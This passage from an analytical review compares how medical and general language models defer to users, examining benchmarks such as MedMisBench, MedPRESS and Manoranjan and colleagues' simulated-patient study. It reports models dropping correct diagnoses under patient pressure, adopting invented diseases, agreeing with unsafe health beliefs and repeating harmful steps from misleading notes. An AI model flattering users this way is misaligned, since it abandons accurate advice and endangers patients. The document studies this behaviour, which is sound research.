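I would also be careful with MedGemma's clean accuracy, which is surprisingly low for a model that Google trained on medical exam questions. It answered 55.7% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 77.2% for Gemma 4 26B. Qwen3.6-27B also combines low clean accuracy with many erratic flips. Real instability would produce this pattern, but so would replies that broke off early or that the scoring program misread.

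Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt contains a claim for every option, a true one for the correct answer and false ones for the rest. A model can't simply agree with the prompt, because the claims contradict each other. Mean accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no claims. GPT-5.4 lost only 4.2% of its correct answers at medium effort. MedGemma lost 52.0%, more than any other configuration, even though the prompt now included support for the right answer. That looks more like trouble telling true medical statements from false ones, which medical training should reduce, than like eagerness to agree.

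These results don't show whether medical training made MedGemma better or worse, because Google built it from Gemma 3, and the panel includes the later Gemma 4 but not Gemma 3.

### Resistance and disclosure in one safety score

In MedOmni-45°, the two closed models, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high, resisted hints about 10 percentage points better than the open models. Of these two, only o4-mini-high is a reasoning model. The open group includes the reasoning models QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, as well as the general model Llama-3.3-70B. Whether a model's weights are public therefore predicts its resistance better than whether it reasons at length.

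The main result is different because Ji and colleagues rank the models by a composite safety score, a weighted sum of resistance and disclosure. QwQ-32B has the highest score, mainly because its disclosure rate is up to 84%, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4o. They left o4-mini-high out of the disclosure measure because it often declined to write out its reasoning.

Suppose a composite score weights resistance and disclosure equally. A model that resists 90% of hints and discloses 25% of those it follows scores 57.5, while one that resists 80% and discloses 80% of those it follows scores 80, although the first gives half as many people the wrong answer. Disclosure is somewhat useful to a doctor who reads the reasoning and can discount an answer that relies on a hint. The woman with the swollen calf would gain little from a note that her own remark had influenced the diagnosis, because she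 would still think she was having a panic attack.

On the exam questions that Ji and colleagues took from the existing set, the correlation between resistance and disclosure across models was −0.72, so models that resisted more tended to disclose less. The paper mistakenly says that more susceptible models disclosed less. On the newly written questions, the correlation was −0.03.

The benchmark's name comes from a plot of safety against accuracy, with a 45° line where the two scores are equal. QwQ-32B comes closest to the line, at 43.81°. The angle depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so a model with 60 on both would be exactly on the line, while one with a safety score of 75 and an accuracy of 85 would be at about 41°. QwQ-32B had the lowest accuracy of the seven models, 78.2%, which brings it closer to the line.

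HuatuoGPT-o1 is at the other end of the ranking, with a low safety score, although its accuracy of 82.6% was second only to GPT-4o's 82.8%. Ji and colleagues conclude that medical pretraining isn't enough to make a model robust, based on a group of "medically specialized" models made up of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B is a general model, and the paper's own description of the experiment lists it as one. An earlier version of the paper also included o4-mini-high in the group, which isn't a medical model either. HuatuoGPT-o1 is therefore the only medical model in the group in both versions.

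HuatuoGPT-o1 is a poor test of medical pretraining because it is also a reasoning model, so its low score could come from either kind of training. The score is also a composite, so a low value could mean that HuatuoGPT-o1 follows more hints than the other open models, or only that it mentions them less.

Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to be less safe, with a correlation of −0.53. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the seven accuracies span less than five points and a correlation of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in five among seven unrelated pairs of numbers.

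### Size, base model and maker

The models in a ranking differ in many ways at once. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B has more than twice as many parameters as QwQ-32B, comes from a different developer and had different preference training before any medical or reasoning training. GPT-5.4 and MedGemma also differ in developer and preference training, and probably differ greatly in size. If a medical model ranks below a general one, any of these differences could be the reason.

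Testing more questions doesn't make up for testing too few medical models. MedMisBench has almost 11,000 questions, enough to measure MedGemma's losses very precisely, but MedGemma is the only medical model it tests. To draw conclusions about medical models as a group, researchers would need to test many of them, or know that models without medical training hardly differ from one another. But in EchoBench, the general models range from 38.5% to 95.2%. Three of the four medical models either fall inside that range or exceed it by less than three points, and LLaVA-Med exceeds it by less than four.

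In EchoBench, Yuan and colleagues point out that LLaVA-Med did worse on both accuracy and deference than the general LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model from the same family. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training, because the 1.5 version of LLaVA-Med uses Mistral-7B as its language model, while LLaVA-v1.5-7B uses Vicuna. Their language training differed before either saw a medical image, which may account for part of the 43-point gap in their adoption rates.

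The same problem affects claims about reasoning. QwQ-32B and GPT-4o differ in how long they reason, but also in size, developer and nearly everything else. A reasoning model could resist hints less because its developer did little to discourage sycophancy, even though longer reasoning might have helped it resist them.

### More reasoning effort in the same model

Zhou and colleagues ran four of the models in MedMisBench at both a lower and a higher effort setting, which avoids this problem, at least for reasoning. The table gives the share of each model's initially correct answers that became wrong after a single false claim, first overall and then by how the prompt presented the claim: as the patient's belief, as a plain statement with no source, or as coming from a guideline, protocol or senior doctor.

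| Model and effort | Clean accuracy | All claims | Patient | No source | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 53.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 36.1% | 6.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3% | 42.6% | 15.3% | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 39.9% | 12.1% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro, low | 83.1% | 61.7% | 13.6% | 77.3% | 91.5% |
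| Gemini-3.1-pro, high | 83.5% | 65.0% | 13.9% | 84.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% | 14.2% | 41.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, medium | 77.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% | 67.7% | 78.8% |

More effort raised clean accuracy in every model, though by very little in Gemini-3.1-pro. It also made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 defer slightly less, so they lost fewer of their correct answers, but both Gemini models deferred more. The largest change by far was in Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, where the share of correct answers lost rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

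The extra correct answers at a higher setting probably come from harder questions, but that can't account for flash-lite's jump. Even if it had lost all 6.6 extra points of accuracy, it would still have lost about half of the rest. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the change in denominator matters more. Each lost about 30 correct answers per 100 questions at either setting, but their rates improved because they began and ended with more correct answers.

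These shifts are much smaller than the difference between developers. Gemini-3.1-pro at high effort and GPT-5.4 at medium effort have similar clean accuracy (83.5% and 81.3%), but Gemini-3.1-pro lost 65.0% of its correct answers and GPT-5.4 lost 36.1%. Each company defines its own effort levels, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of effort from other differences between the models, but Gemini-3.1-pro lost almost as much at low effort.

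Zhou and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models were easier to mislead because another Gemini model wrote the claims. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the claims for 600 questions, and the order of the models stayed the same. Gemini-3.1-pro lost 63.0% of its correct answers with the new claims and 63.8% with the originals, while Claude lost 40.6% and 35.0%.

The effect of more effort depended on the source of the false claim. When the claim had no source, losses were greater at higher effort in all four models, although the increases in GPT-5.4 and Claude were under two points. When the claim was a patient's belief, more effort reduced losses in GPT-5.4 and Claude, while losses barely changed in the Gemini models. All of flash-lite's deterioration came from the two kinds of claim other than patient beliefs.

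A possible reason is that a statement without a source looks like part of the exam question. A model that reasons longer may take the statement as a premise and work out what follows, while "the patient believes" may prompt it to check the claim. If so, extended reasoning makes a model better at using whatever it accepts, and whether that helps depends on whether the model questions the claim first. Zhou and colleagues did not examine the models' reasoning to test this, so the explanation is a guess.

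The wording itself seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues swapped the sources on a smaller set of questions, so that claims first presented as a patient's belief became an authority's view or a plain statement, and vice versa. Claims presented as patients' beliefs were still much less damaging. In EchoBench, remarks that invoked a confident physician or a senior colleague were also among the most effective. In MedOmni-45°, however, hints that cited clinical guidelines affected the models' answers very little. This may be because a MedMisBench claim usually contains a specific false rule for the case, such as a threshold or an exception, while a guideline hint only attaches a guideline's name to an option.

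The patient column is the closest match for a patient who suggests her own diagnosis, and its figures are far lower than the headline ones. In that column, the four closed models lost between 6.0% and 15.3% of their correct answers, and MedGemma lost 38.0%. But these prompts still report the patient's belief in the third person, inside an exam question. The woman with the swollen calf is the user, so a model that has learned to agree with users could well accept her suggestion more often than one attributed to a patient in the question.

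## Medical models compared with the general models they were built from

Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B have the same developer, size and pretraining, but only MedGemma has had medical training. If MedGemma defers less to a suggested wrong diagnosis, medical training is a likely reason. Manoranjan and colleagues tested both models on the same conversations, so their study is the best published test of how medical training affects deference.

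### What a shared base leaves open

Manoranjan and colleagues call Gemma-3-27B the base model of MedGemma-27B, but they tested the finished chat version of Gemma. Google gave MedGemma-27B its own post-training run, so it seems to have been built from the same pretrained model as the chat version, not from the chat version itself. Post-training shapes how a model responds to users, so any difference between the two runs could affect deference, even if that difference is unrelated to medicine.

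According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the main known difference is that the medical model was trained on a large number of exam questions, with 182,806 from Indian entrance exams and 9,275 from US licensing exams. Two sets of questions from the public add only about 4,000. The published list is incomplete. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later version, mentions that the first 27B model was also trained on questions about electronic health records. Google also released a second 27B model that reads images, and Manoranjan and colleagues don't say which of the two they used.

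The models also differ in accuracy when no wrong diagnosis is suggested. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, Google reports 87.7% for MedGemma-27B and 74.9% for Gemma-3-27B. MedGemma's score relied on extra computation at the time of answering, so the gap probably overstates what the medical training added. In Manoranjan and colleagues' test, with thinking modes off and no answer options, MedGemma named the right diagnosis first in 46.4% of MedQA cases and Gemma in 40.2%.

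Other pairs can be even less closely matched. *Med42-v2* (2024) describes medical models built on Llama 3 that went through medical instruction training and then their own alignment stage. If one of them defers to a suggested wrong diagnosis less often than Llama 3 does, the reason could be the alignment stage rather than the medical training.

### A patient who adds no clinical facts

Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote 1,391 cases, 527 from MedQA and 864 from DiagnosisArena, as patients' own accounts. The model being tested read each account and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, then played the patient and pressed a single belief over three messages, under instructions never to add symptoms, test results or history. The researchers repeated each conversation five times.

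The researchers varied how wrong the patient's belief was. For example, a woman with a swollen calf might insist that she had pneumonia, a close alternative taken from the exam question's wrong options. She might also insist on psoriasis, a real disease that explains none of her symptoms, blame her gallbladder, or name an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". In another condition, the patient's belief was correct. An emergency physician among the researchers checked 350 cases and found only seven in which the supposedly unrelated disease was a reasonable possibility.

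The patient argued in one of four roles: an anxious reader of health forums, someone who couldn't face the model's diagnosis, a user who had heard something different from other AI systems, or a person with a rare disease who had long been dismissed. Models adopted the patient's belief most often in the last role, in 43.0% of conversations on average. This role is a slight exception to the rule about clinical facts, because it describes someone who has been ill for a long time and has seen many doctors, and a model could reasonably treat a long illness as evidence.

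Two more patients were controls. One accepted the diagnosis and asked practical questions, and the other expressed vague doubt without naming an alternative. The table shows how often each model had changed its leading diagnosis after three messages, and how a close alternative affected its accuracy on MedQA.

| Model | Changed, close alternative | Changed, vague doubt | MedQA accuracy before | Points lost | Correct diagnoses kept |
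|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 91.5% | 40.2% | 31.9 | 17.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 17.1 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% | 95.1% | 28.9% | 21.7 | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.2% | 78.6% | 47.8% | 22.8 | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 11.3 | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 33.9% | 42.9% | 55.0% | 11.4 | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.5% | 76.4% | 19.9% | 11.7 | 37.3% |
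| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 63.3% | 43.4% | 12.0 | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 60.3% | 11.6 | 79.4% |

MedGemma did much better than Gemma on every measure. When the patient pressed a close alternative, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for Gemma. These rates cover every case, including those the model first got wrong, so both models are scored on the same set. The 31-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance or drift, because each rate is based on more than 20,000 conversations and neither model changed its diagnosis in more than 6.2% of conversations with the patient who accepted it.

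MedGemma adopted the invented disease in 26.2% of conversations, compared with 50.0% for Gemma. In one published example, a man who had worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years had the typical X-ray signs of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaled dust. Gemma diagnosed silicosis with the highest confidence. The patient replied that silicosis would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. Gemma moved that name to the top of its list and added "Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis", a real lung disease, in brackets, which made the answer worse by giving the invented name a medical meaning.

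Much of MedGemma's advantage over Gemma appears only when the misleading message is repeated. Averaged over all the wrong beliefs, Gemma had changed its diagnosis in 38.4% of conversations after the first message and in 71.0% after the third. MedGemma ended at about 36%, and at least 70% of its changes came right after the first message, so its rate at that point was at least 25%. The gap between the models was therefore at most about 13 points after one message and about 35 points after three. A benchmark with only one misleading message could easily miss most of MedGemma's advantage.

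### Size and model family

Size helped less than medical training did. When the patient pressed a close alternative, Llama-3.3-70B changed its diagnosis 15 points less often than Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3.5-27B 6 points less often than Qwen3.5-9B. The larger Llama model also kept more of its correct diagnoses (49.3%, compared with 20.8% for the smaller one). Both lost about the same number of accuracy points, but the smaller model started at only 28.9% accuracy. The Llama models also come from different releases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

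Model family mattered most. Qwen3.5-27B changed its diagnosis 45 points less often than Gemma-3-27B, which is the same size. The small Qwen model has a third of the parameters of MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma 3, and no special medical training, but it resisted a close alternative diagnosis better. Someone choosing a model for patients would have gained more by switching from Gemma 3 to Qwen3.5 than by switching to MedGemma.

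### The same family under pressure to approve unsafe choices

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested the 27B pair again, along with the 4B versions. Its 600 conversations concern unsafe health beliefs, not diagnoses. The user wants the model to agree, for example, that it is fine to take two acetaminophen products at once or that worrying symptoms can wait. Over five turns, the user cites personal experience, then friends and family, then something found online, and finally demands agreement. A language model classified each reply as unsafe agreement, safe advice or ambiguous.

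| Model | Unsafe agreement | Safe advice | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 16.4% | 15.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 46.2% | 20.2% | 33.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4% | 24.4% | 14.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 47.6% | 32.2% | 20.1% |

Both medical models agreed with unsafe beliefs less often, but only part of that drop became safe advice. At 4B, unsafe agreement fell by 21.7 points, while safe advice rose by only 3.8. Most of the drop was offset by more replies that took no clear side. At 27B, safe advice rose by 7.8 points, more than half the drop in unsafe agreement. An ambiguous reply is better than telling someone with a swollen calf that she can wait, but it may not get her to a hospital. MedGemma-27B still agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in 87.9% of conversations.

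Rankings of unrelated models differ between the two studies. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst model in Manoranjan and colleagues' test with a close alternative, far behind MedGemma-27B, but in MedPRESS it agreed with unsafe beliefs slightly less often than MedGemma-27B (43.0% against 47.6%). The order within the Gemma pair was the same in both studies, which is a good reason to trust comparisons within a pair over general rankings.

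### Pairs with weaker or conflicting results

The comparison between Llama-3 8B and its medical version, Med42, gave a less clear result. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) told both models that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer. Med42 was more accurate than Llama-3 and was less affected by whether those physicians were experienced or novices, though a confident tone still had an effect. But the claims barely affected Llama-3 either, and sometimes its accuracy rose, so medical training had little deference to reduce.

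The wording of that test also makes the result harder to interpret. At least one prompt included the instruction to "choose the correct answer accordingly", so a model that followed the physicians was partly obeying an instruction. The supplement labels the same prompt as hedged, although its claim that the physicians "ruled out" the answer is unhedged. Ruling out the right answer also differs from suggesting a wrong one, because the model still has to choose among the remaining answers.

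Two studies comparing the medical model LLaVA-Med with the general model LLaVA-1.5 reached opposite results. In EchoBench, Yuan and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med adopted wrong suggestions far more often than LLaVA-1.5. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) found that LLaVA-Med resisted more. They challenged the models' correct answers about medical images by citing a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or current guidelines. LLaVA-Med kept between 13.9% and 22.0% of its correct answers, depending on the question set, while LLaVA-1.5 kept less than 1%.

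Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of medical training, because the two models are only loosely matched. Aranya and Desai's resistance figures may also be too low. Qwen3-VL, another model they tested, kept none of its answers on any of the three question sets. They don't explain how they decided that an open-ended answer had changed, so they may have counted some reworded answers as deference.

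However, poor instruction-following could explain both results, a possibility neither study tested. In EchoBench, a model that just repeats part of the prompt appears to defer. Aranya and Desai ask the model to reconsider an answer it has already given, so a model that ignores the request appears to resist.

HuatuoGPT-o1 and OpenBioLLM would make useful additions, but no published test seems to compare either with its own base model on suggested diagnoses.

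### Why MedGemma might hold its diagnosis

Greater medical knowledge explains little of MedGemma's advantage over Gemma. Per 100 MedQA conversations, MedGemma started with 6.2 more correct diagnoses than Gemma, and after the patient pressed a close alternative it still had about 28 of its original correct diagnoses, compared with Gemma's 7. Even if those 28 included all 6.2 extra diagnoses, MedGemma would have kept more than half of the rest, three times Gemma's share. Across the nine models, higher starting accuracy didn't reliably mean smaller losses. Qwen3.5-9B started slightly less accurate than MedGemma and kept more of its correct diagnoses.

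The DiagnosisArena cases are stronger evidence against the knowledge explanation. The two models were about equally poor at naming the exact diagnosis (9.5% for MedGemma and 7.6% for Gemma), although the strict matching rule probably understates both figures. Yet MedGemma changed its diagnosis far less often. When the suggestion was a close alternative, MedGemma changed its diagnosis in 50.5% of conversations and Gemma in 77.0%. When it was an invented disease, the rates were 31.9% and 68.2%. MedGemma evidently kept many diagnoses that the researchers scored as wrong. These cases also make it unlikely that MedGemma did well only because it had trained on MedQA questions.

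Firmer confidence is a more promising explanation, and Manoranjan and colleagues have some evidence on it. Both models rated their confidence in nearly every leading diagnosis at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings are of little use. The researchers also measured internal certainty, which is the share of probability among the candidate diagnoses that a model gave its leading one before writing anything. Each model was less likely to give up the diagnoses it was more certain about. But when the patient voiced vague doubt, MedGemma gave up the fifth of diagnoses it was least certain about less often (57.0%) than Gemma gave up the fifth it was most certain about (80.9%).

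The fifths in that comparison are relative to each model, so MedGemma's least certain diagnoses could in principle have higher absolute certainty than Gemma's most certain ones. Confidence looks even less protective in Aranya and Desai's test on radiology images, where the image-reading MedGemma gave its correct answers an average probability of 94%, the highest of the six models, but kept only 2.7% of them under pressure. This was a different version of MedGemma on a different task, and the doubts about how they counted changes apply here too, but high confidence clearly doesn't guarantee resistance.

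The results seem to fit best with medical training having made MedGemma less reactive to a user's displeasure, more than it improved the model's judgment of rival diagnoses. MedGemma's largest advantage over Gemma came when the patient expressed doubt without naming another diagnosis, which left no medical claim to assess. MedGemma changed its diagnosis in 40.5% of those conversations, the lowest rate of all nine models, compared with 91.5% for Gemma. When the patient named a close alternative, MedGemma did worse than both Qwen models and both closed models. It was also the only model that gave up its top-rated diagnoses more often when the patient named a diagnosis than when the patient only expressed doubt.

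This would make sense given the training material. In hundreds of thousands of exam questions, the model reads a case and gives an answer, and the patient never replies. The model could also have learned to stick to its answers from the larger model whose answers it was trained to reproduce. Nobody outside Google can tell these explanations apart from the published information.

A model that reacts less to users might also react less to new facts, which would be dangerous. If the woman first mentions only her breathlessness and adds the swollen calf later, the model should revise its diagnosis. Manoranjan and colleagues couldn't test this, because their patient never adds a fact. The *MedGemma Technical Report* provides some evidence that MedGemma-27B can still use what patients tell it. The model did better than Gemma-3-27B in simulated consultations where it had to question a patient and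 order tests before making a diagnosis, and it scored only slightly lower on general benchmarks.

Some medical models may pay less attention to the details of a case than general models from the same family. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited clinical details in exam questions, for example by changing "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". They counted how often a model neither mentioned the new wording in its reasoning nor changed its answer. Llama-3.1-8B missed 72% of the edits in this way, compared with 89% for OpenBioLLM-8B, 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1 and 68% for Med42-8B. Mistral-7B missed 80% and its medical relative BioMistral 96%. Three of the four medical models therefore missed more edits than the general model from their family, although keeping the answer was usually defensible and a model that writes little reasoning has fewer chances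 to mention an edit. A model that overlooks details could do well on a test of deference because it also overlooks the suggested diagnosis.

### What one pair can establish

The Gemma pair shows that medical training doesn't always make a chat model more deferential, which counts against the broad conclusion of Mehda and colleagues' review that specialization makes deference worse. The pair doesn't show that medical training generally reduces deference, since adding a narrow medical stage to a finished chat model may well have a different effect.

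Gemma 3 lost more accuracy under pressure than any other model in the study, so almost any further change to its training might have brought it closer to the rest. Training on the same medical material might do little for Qwen3.5-27B, which already changes its diagnosis less often than MedGemma when the patient names a close alternative.

The missing experiment is to give Gemma 3 the same post-training as MedGemma, but with 400,000 exam questions in law or engineering. If the resulting model resisted pressure from patients as well as MedGemma does, the cause would be practice at committing to answers, and the medical content would have little to do with it. Until then, comparing Gemma 3 with MedGemma supports a claim about Google's training method more than one about medical knowledge. That claim also covers only patients who press without giving clinical reasons, because MedMisBench, which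 tested MedGemma against fabricated evidence, did not include Gemma 3.

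## The same model with more or less reasoning

Two studies from 2026 compared models from the same family with more and less reasoning and drew opposite conclusions. Lopez and colleagues found that more reasoning protected some models from a misleading clinician and made little difference to others. Christophe and colleagues concluded that more reasoning makes models more vulnerable when the user claims to be a medical expert.

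### A clinician's list that omits the diagnosis

Lopez and colleagues took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between January 2024 and January 2026, and cut each one off before the doctors began to discuss it. In one condition the model received only the case. In another it also received a clinician's notes, which listed possible diagnoses and recommended next steps. To make the notes misleading, the researchers deleted the true diagnosis and replaced the good next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. For the woman with the swollen calf, such notes might list a panic attack, pneumonia and a cracked rib, and recommend a sedative and discharge.

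The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The researchers ran each case 20 times per condition on 21 variants of eight models, and measured how often the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the model's own list. Misleading notes lowered this rate by an average of 5.4 percentage points, with statistically significant drops in 14 variants. The rate fell most in two models that don't reason at length, GPT-4o (29.8 points) and Llama-3.3-70B (17.2 points).

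GPT-5 without reasoning lost 10.4 points, compared with 1.7 to 4.4 at low, medium and high effort. In Qwen3-80B, the Instruct version lost 11.7 points and the Thinking version 3.9. These are the paper's most striking results on reasoning, but both compare separate models. The paper's "GPT-5 without reasoning" is a chat version with its own knowledge cutoff, and Qwen's developer released the Instruct and Thinking versions separately. The models in each comparison may have been trained differently in ways that affect how much they defer to a suggested diagnosis.

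The next table covers only models that kept the same weights at every setting. The losses come from the paper's supplementary figures.

| Model | Points lost to misleading notes, from least to most reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal 5.5, low 4.3, medium 2.8, high 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off 3.2, 1,024 tokens 4.9, 16,000 tokens 1.6, 32,000 tokens 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off 3.1, 1,024 tokens 5.2, 16,000 tokens 1.1, 32,000 tokens 0.8 |
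| Gemini 3 Flash | low 2.9, high 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low 0.7, high none (a gain of 0.2) |

GPT-5's losses fall with each increase in reasoning effort. But even at minimal effort it lost about half as much as the chat version, although the two listed the right diagnosis equally often without notes (75.1% and 75.5%). More than half of the improvement from 10.4 to 1.7 points therefore comes from the difference between the two models. The remaining 3.8 points, gained as GPT-5's effort increased, are better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

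The other models show no steady trend. All five lost less at their highest setting than at their lowest, which may mean that more reasoning generally helps, but most of the differences are tiny. With 61 cases, one case going from always right to always wrong moves the result by 1.6 points.

The length of Claude's reasoning may also differ less between settings than the settings themselves do. Each setting is a thinking budget, which caps the reasoning trace at a certain number of tokens (short pieces of text), and a model needn't use its whole budget. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports how many tokens models used on short management scenarios. With budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437, 575 and 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, apparently because the service that routed the requests converted each budget to the same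 effort level. Claude probably reasons for longer on a difficult hospital case. But Lopez and colleagues also report a limit of 8,192 output tokens for every closed model. If that limit included the trace, Claude could not have used either of its two larger budgets in full.

### Cases the models may have seen before

The journal had published the cases, so the answers may have been in some models' training data. That should make those models harder to mislead, so Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. They report that no model did significantly better on the older cases, but their table marks the difference as significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all four settings when the notes were misleading.

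Misleading notes did not lower Sonnet's score on the 31 older cases. On the 30 newer ones, they lowered it by 7.5 points both without thinking and with the largest thinking budget, so reasoning gave no visible protection where Sonnet couldn't rely on memory. The newer cases might be harder, but the overall losses in the table probably make Sonnet look more robust than it is.

In the same check, GPT-5's losses on the 39 cases published after its cutoff fell from 6.9 points at minimal effort to 4.2, 3.0 and 0.5 at the higher settings. The 22 older cases showed no trend. Better recall of published answers therefore can't explain why more effort helped. Both groups are small, and nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on new cases.

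### Whether reasoning just makes GPT-5 ignore the notes

GPT-5 seems to have resisted misleading notes without making less use of notes in general. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, GPT-5 also listed it in about 97% of runs at every effort setting. Gemini 3 Pro at high effort, however, gained only 9.2 points from a good list, the smallest gain of any variant. Bad lists may have had almost no effect on it partly because it makes little use of any list.

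GPT-5's result doesn't show good judgement, because a model could do well in both conditions by merging the clinician's list with its own. GPT-5 could return three to seven diagnoses, and the misleading list contained wrong diagnoses but no argument against the right one. A stricter measure is how often the correct diagnosis comes first. Misleading notes significantly reduced that rate in 13 of the 21 variants, almost the same number as on the lenient measure, so allowing long lists probably doesn't conceal a harmful effect in many more models.

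### Repeating harmful next steps

The misleading notes also recommended 246 steps that a clinician had rated as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps each model included in its own plan, with and without the notes. The notes raised GPT-4o's overlap with the harmful steps by 34.2 percentage points. The increase was 15.5 points for the chat version of GPT-5, 4.5 to 6.5 points for the reasoning versions, and at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

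Across model families, more reasoning didn't consistently reduce this echoing. Even in GPT-5, most of the gap is between the chat version and the reasoning model, whose reasoning settings differ from one another by only two points. A doctor who switched from the chat version to the reasoning model would get much safer plans, but might gain little from then raising the reasoning setting.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
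|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.5% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 59.3% | 48.5% | 37.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 39.0% | 34.3% | 31.1% | 11.1% |

This table gives the share of harmful steps that a model recommended in at least one of 20 runs, by the worst harm the step could cause. The figures therefore overstate what a doctor would see in a single answer. They also include steps that a model would have recommended anyway. Gemini's plans hardly changed when it was given the notes, yet they included 39.0% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, so the notes can't be the source of most of them. More reassuringly, the share fell with each increase in severity in 14 of the 21 variants.

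According to the paper's abstract, "inference-time scaling" reduced harmful echoing by 57.9% to 83.5%. The term here refers to running the same case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers, which is a separate technique from longer reasoning. Averaged over all variants, this majority vote cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful steps that experts had recommended. It works because most models repeat a bad step only some of the time. GPT-4o repeats many of them consistently, and 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps remained after its vote.

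### Notes from real clinicians

Researchers had written or edited the misleading notes, and real doctors may be wrong in less persuasive ways. Lopez and colleagues therefore reused notes from an earlier trial in which 28 clinicians had assessed six cases. In 25 of the 92 assessments, the clinician had missed the diagnosis and omitted the steps needed to reach it. The researchers gave each of these notes to GPT-4o 20 times, unedited.

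Across the 25 assessments, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96.4% of runs without the notes and 61.2% with them. This 35-point loss is close to the same model's 29.8-point loss with the constructed notes, so the constructed notes don't seem to have been unrealistically misleading. The whole loss came from two of the five cases, where the rate fell from 90.0% to 2.2% and from 100% to 77.5%. In the other three it stayed at 100%, so the average loss is a poor guide to how a colleague's wrong diagnosis will affect any particular case.

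The researchers chose GPT-4o because it already diagnosed these cases almost perfectly on its own, so stronger models had little room to improve. That argument is reasonable for unaided accuracy, but it is weak grounds for leaving out reasoning models when the notes are misleading, because GPT-4o then loses a third of its correct diagnoses. The study doesn't test whether reasoning protects a model from real clinicians' mistakes.

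### The claim that reasoning models collapse before experts

Christophe and colleagues compared the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 at three sizes, using a much blunter suggestion, "I think the correct answer is x". In a second version, the user first claimed to be a medical expert. According to the paper, Thinking models resisted the plain suggestion about as well as Instruct models, but their resistance collapsed when the user claimed expertise. The researchers suggest that the reasoning trace helps the model rationalize by connecting what it knows to what the expert claims.

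The table in the paper's appendix doesn't support this, because it gives identical figures for the plain and expert suggestions in all six of these models. The adoption rates below are raw because of the problems with the paper's adjusted score.

| Qwen3 version | Clean accuracy | Adoption, plain suggestion | Adoption, expert suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Instruct | 74.0% | 21% | 21% |
| 4B Thinking | 77.1% | 27% | 27% |
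| 30B Instruct | 85.6% | 13% | 13% |
| 30B Thinking | 89.6% | 9% | 9% |
| 235B Instruct | 91.4% | 12% | 12% |
| 235B Thinking | 92.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Original 4B | 71.9% | 31% | 53% |
| Original 30B | 86.1% | 13% | 45% |
| Original 235B | 91.6% | 9% | 38% |

Even the accuracies under the two suggestions match to a hundredth of a point. Such a match across six models is unlikely to be chance, so one set of figures is probably a copy of the other. The claimed collapse therefore rests on a bar chart that the table contradicts. If the plain column is genuine, reasoning made the smallest model more deferential and the two larger ones slightly less so.

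The last three rows are also puzzling. They show the collapse that Christophe and colleagues describe, but in the original Qwen3 models, which can run with thinking on or off (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The researchers don't state which mode they used. If thinking was on, these rows are the best evidence for their claim. If it was off, models also collapse without extended reasoning when an expert suggests the wrong diagnosis, and the claim is much weaker.

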